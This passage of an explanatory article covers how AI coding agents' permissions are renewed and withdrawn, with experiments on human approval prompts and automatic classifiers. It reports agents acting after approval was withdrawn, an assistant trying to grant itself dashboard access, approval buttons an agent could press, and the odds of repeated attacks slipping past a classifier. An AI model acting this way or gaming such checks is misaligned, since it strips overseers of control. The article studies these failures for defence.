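| 09:59:59.8 | The verifier confirms that grant 2 is current |
| 10:00:00.0 | The reviewer withdraws edits to migrations |
| 10:00:00.2 | The repository's host saves the migration edit |

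Checking permission more often shortens the gap between the check and the edit but doesn't close it, and an attacker who can delay the request can lengthen it. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the host checks permission and saves the edit in one indivisible step. The withdrawal then can't fall between the check and the save, so the host refuses the edit if permission has already been withdrawn, and any edit it saved earlier was permitted at the time.

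At that moment, at least one complete justification must hold. It consists of a live approval for this exact action, the facts that the approval assumed, any earlier steps that had to finish, and permission to use this route. If $C$ is the set of justifications offered for an action and $x$ is the current situation together with the action, the rule is

$$\text{permitted}(x, C) \iff \exists J \in C : \text{Valid}(x, J)$$

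All the parts must belong to the same justification $J$. Suppose the developer approved a push of version 7 of the code, later approved a push of version 8, and then withdrew the second approval. A program that checks each part separately might find the live approval for version 7, confirm that the code is currently at version 8, and push version 8, which no live approval covers.

Telling the agent about a withdrawal helps, but it isn't a substitute. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions stated that they could make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During each task, an owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. With no protection at the service, the models completed this many tasks without authority:

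| Model | No notice | Notice sent | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. The other models often didn't use it. Sometimes a model has no opportunity to check, because LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can pause for a person's approval and then carry out the action without calling the model again. In 23 runs where the facts changed during that pause, LangChain made 28 unauthorized changes, but it made none when Santos-Grueiro's check was added.

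The check also worked for software releases. In tests with the coding agent OpenHands, three models tried to publish code after the owner had withdrawn approval for the production branch. A Git server that checked only the state of the code accepted all 12 attempts, while one that also checked the approval, in the same step as the update, accepted none. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent then published to a staging branch for which it had separate approval, as its instructions allowed. The code passed its tests in every case, so a benchmark that scored only the result would have counted the forbidden releases as successes.

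The zeros arise partly because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. The method also requires that every relevant action pass through the protected service and that someone list the facts each approval depends on.

It is harder to apply when one organisation holds the approvals and another holds the data, because they can't easily share one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use permit for one exact action that expires quickly. The approval service issues it after checking the current approval, and the data service uses it up in the same step as the change. If the reservation lasts for $\tau$ and each organisation's clock is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the action can happen no later than

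$$\tau + 2\varepsilon$$

after the service issues the permit. A withdrawal during that time doesn't stop it. Stopping it would require a way to cancel reservations, or closer coordination between the two services.

Choosing $\tau$ involves the same trade-off as choosing a token lifetime, on a much smaller scale. When sixteen programs worked at once on separate items across two machines, 96.75% of actions finished before a 100-millisecond reservation expired, and all finished before a 300-millisecond reservation expired. For the release, a reservation of that length would leave Tuesday's withdrawn permission usable for less than a second, compared with five minutes for a short-lived token. But it would protect only edits for which the repository's host required a reservation, and the host would have to refuse the older tokens that work without one.

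## How often should a person be asked again?

An attacker can't reuse an old approval if no approval outlasts its task. Refusing all reuse reduced attack success to zero in the AgentDojo experiment, but over three days it would also make the release agent stop repeatedly to ask the developer for approval, sometimes at night. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that nobody can start a large task and walk away when every command and file change needs approval. Frequent requests may also weaken security, because a developer who has answered hundreds of them may stop reading them. If she approves a request without reading it, her approval protects the release no better than an old one would.

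*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests designing agents to ask for consent as rarely as possible, but also warns against treating consent as static. This advice is opinion, but since early 2026 researchers have also measured how people answer agents' requests.

### How people answer permission prompts

The worry that people stop paying attention to repeated requests predates AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which Android users paid little attention to permissions and people became less attentive to browser warnings as the warnings were repeated.

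Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject some plans because they dislike the design, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

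Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Each tester saw only one such command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached fifty prompts may have worked differently from the start. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. Anthropic published the result when it made its automatic alternative the default, but the number of mistakes is too large to dismiss for that reason.

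Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or selected "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users seem to avoid prompts more as they gain experience. In a separate Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*), while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40% (Resilient Cyber, *The Human in the Loop Illusion*).

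Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and people may not notice when they overlook something.

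Describing actions in plain language helps less than one might hope. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Every prompt described the action in ordinary language, including any amount or recipient.

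| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model forwarded all seven unrequested actions to participants in the second group, who therefore saw the same bad requests among fewer good ones. They blocked no more of the bad requests than the first group did, so in a session this short, reducing the number of prompts didn't make people more attentive.

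The standing rules did worst because most of them left the decision until the assistant asked. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under these rules, participants had approved 133 when asked. The experiment doesn't show why they approved so many. Only the difference between standing rules and approval of every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

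### Conleash

Conleash tries to make standing rules more useful by offering better choices than "allow once" and "always allow". Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe it as a program that sits between the agent and its MCP tools. It translates each tool call into a boundary,

$$\varphi = \langle l_i, l_o, \tau, E \rangle$$

where $l_i$ is where the data comes from, $l_o$ is where it goes, $\tau$ records whether the data is sensitive, and $E$ is the set of effects, such as reading, writing or deleting. Locations run from narrow to broad: one exact file, its parent folder, then the whole machine. A stored approval covers a new call only if all four parts fit inside the approved boundary. The call's source and destination must be no broader than the approved ones, it can't involve sensitive data unless the approval does, and it can't have any effect that the approval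 leaves out.

Suppose the release agent asks to read one file in the repository's source folder. Conleash lets the developer choose how much to allow, for example that file, its folder or the whole source tree. If she chooses the folder, the agent can later read its other files without asking, but it has to ask before it writes to them, sends them to an outside address or reads a folder elsewhere. Her next answer can widen the boundary again, one part at a time, which Li and colleagues call refinement.

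If several rules cover a call, Conleash applies the most specific ones and prompts the user if those conflict. The user can also state a prohibition in ordinary language, such as never to send files from a certain folder outside the company, and Conleash turns it into a rule that no later approval can override. Conleash tracks sensitive data from step to step, so the rule still blocks a secret file that the agent compresses before emailing.

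Conleash uses a language model to translate the calls into boundaries, but ordinary logic makes the decision. The researchers tested it on 984 sequences of tool calls written by a language model. It permitted 98.3% of the harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of those that needed a prompt or a refusal. Because the correct answers were based on Conleash's own definition of a boundary, the test shows that it applies its boundaries accurately, but not that they are the right ones.

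Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which they had marked 291 calls that crossed a boundary. Conleash caught 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and "always allow" caught none. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided, because auto mode looks for dangerous actions and most of these crossings were ordinary file operations in a new place.

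In a 16-person study, users gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the usual buttons. Every lasting permission in Conleash had a boundary. Reusing earlier permissions removed the prompt for 41.9% of tool calls, and 15 of the 16 users preferred Conleash. Four of the six tasks that compared the two interfaces included a request beyond what the user had allowed, but the main results don't include how often people refused such requests with each interface.

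Conleash can't express "allow for today", so an approval given on Monday doesn't expire on its own. A boundary also doesn't cover a script's contents, so it could miss a change somebody made to a test program overnight.

### Four policies for when to ask

| Policy | Which renewals reach a person | What an attacker gains from one wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every action | All of them | One action, if the approval works only once |
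| Approval per task | The start of each task or phase, and anything outside it | Whatever the task permits, until it ends |
| Standing rules for low-risk actions | Anything the rules don't cover | Every action that matches the bad rule, until somebody removes it |
| An automatic classifier | Those the classifier passes on | One action that no person saw, and perhaps a trick that works again |

Asking for approval of every action limits the damage from each mistake and gives the user the most chances to notice something odd. This policy blocked the most in Yan's study. Anthropic's testers did far worse, though they were reading shell commands while doing other work. The policy seems best suited to short tasks with few requests and effects that are easy to understand, and very little of a three-day release is like that.

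With per-task approval, the developer judges a plan, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans. But per-task approval depends on where the task ends. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve a type of action for a session. However, a harness can restore a session long after its task is over. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that new sessions in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, started without the old permissions, but a reopened session still had its folder access. They found no way to withdraw that access inside the app.

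Standing rules make sense for actions that are easy to undo and narrow enough to describe. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends rules for precise commands such as `cargo test`, and warns that a rule for `python` often removes the boundary it was meant to preserve. Users also need a way to revoke rules. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions.

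Classifiers reduce interruptions the most. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) introduced a reviewing agent for Codex and report that sessions using it stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode. Claude Code's auto mode allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, and sends most other actions to a classifier. It also suspends standing rules broad enough to allow any code to run, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

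Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Sometimes it treated approval of a similar action as approval of the new one, which is close to replay, although no stored rule was involved.

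An attacker can also try more than once. If a classifier misses a dangerous action with probability $q$, and its decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.11$, at least one of three attempts succeeds 30% of the time, and at least one of twenty succeeds 90% of the time. Claude Code limits such retries by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Real decisions aren't independent, since a classifier will often judge similar commands alike. That protects the user when the classifier is right, but an attacker who finds one command that passes may be able to use it on many people.

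In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks using planted instructions succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks on the same models succeeded on average, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result. The effect of an automatic reviewer is clearer with GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it in Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's reviewer.

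A team can combine these policies by letting a classifier handle unfamiliar but minor actions and always sending a small set of renewals to a person, regardless of the classifier's output. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### What a renewal request should show

A person can't judge a renewal from a command alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

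A renewal request needs three things that a first request may lack or leave vague:

- **What has changed since the last approval.** If the script, tool, model or policy is different, the request should name the difference. *When Consent Outlives Context* recommends this whenever a change alters what the approved action means.
- **The exact effect.** The request should name the files, branch or account that the action will alter, whether anybody can undo it, and how it relates to the task. A plain description of the effect isn't enough alone, since Yan's participants had one and still approved many actions outside the task.
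- **How long the permission lasts.** "One push, before noon" is a different decision from "pushes until Thursday".

A list of changes can become as tedious as the prompts it replaces, so it should include only changes that are relevant to the permission. The system also should not treat every "yes" as a lasting preference, because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, repeated approval may come from fatigue. They want users to be able to reject one action without rejecting the whole approach, or the reverse.

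Ordinary code should generate the permission request from the action that will run. An agent that writes its own request can make a bad action sound reasonable, even unintentionally. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its classifier for this reason, and a tired developer shouldn't have to rely on the agent's description either.

### A channel the agent can't operate

Biometric Update's article opens with an assistant that its author's team was testing. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant was supposed to file an access request, but it tried to grant the access itself. If it had been able to press the approval button, the log would have shown a proper approval.

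An agent that controls a browser can press approval buttons, and one with a shell can edit the files that store approval rules, so the confirmation has to come through something the agent can't operate, such as a passkey on the developer's phone. Other routes to the same action need the same protection. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, could open Gmail without the permission that ChatGPT otherwise required.

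A high-risk renewal also needs proof at least as strong as the first grant's. Let $A_0$ be the assurance of the first grant and $A_1, \dots, A_n$ the assurance that each later renewal accepts. An attacker will choose the easiest point to interfere, so the permission is only as well protected as

$$A_{\text{effective}} = \min(A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n)$$

If the developer uses a passkey to grant the right to push but can extend it with a click, an agent that can produce the click can keep the right indefinitely. A weaker check is enough for narrowing a permission, because the reviewer should be able to withdraw access quickly, and a false withdrawal delays the task but gives the agent no new access.

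If the developer were asked for a passkey at every test run, she would learn to tap without looking, so the team should ask for one only when a decision needs her attention.

### Two renewals from the release

Elapsed time alone is a weak reason to interrupt the developer. A wider permission, a changed tool or an effect that is hard to undo is a much better reason. The release includes a renewal of each kind.

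| | Tuesday 22:00 | Wednesday 09:30 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent needs | A new access token for ordinary edits and tests | Permission to edit one migration |
| Change in permission | None | Wider than grant 3 |
| Change in context | None | A failed test, and a reviewer's ban still in force |
| If the decision is wrong | The team can restore the code from its history | The change could later damage a live database |
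| Who decides | The grant service, automatically | The reviewer and the developer |

On Tuesday night, the grant service runs its usual checks, and nothing has changed. Without waking anyone, it issues a short-lived token that permits ordinary edits and tests and expires no later than the grant does on Thursday. The token doesn't permit pushing, which still requires a passkey.

On Wednesday morning, the agent finds that a test fails because a migration lacks a column. Its request to edit the migration may be sensible, but the edit would reverse a decision a person made the day before. Several of the policies above would allow it without asking a person again. A standing rule allowing edits in the repository would cover the migration. So would a Conleash boundary around the whole repository, unless somebody had added a prohibition. Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside the project folder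 without consulting the classifier, so the team would need an explicit rule against migration edits there too.

The grant service should send both people a request like this:

- **Changed since grant 3:** one test now fails. The reviewer's ban on migration edits still applies.
- **Effect:** add one column to the named migration file, with the exact lines shown. The edit doesn't run the migration.
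- **Duration:** one edit, before 11:00 today.

Monday's permission to edit migrations required only a click. The reviewer has since judged these edits risky, so the first grant's level of assurance is too low, and the team should require a passkey from both people. If both approve, grant 4 would allow only this one migration edit and otherwise match grant 3. If either refuses, or nobody answers by 11:00, grant 3 stays in force and the agent can work on something else.
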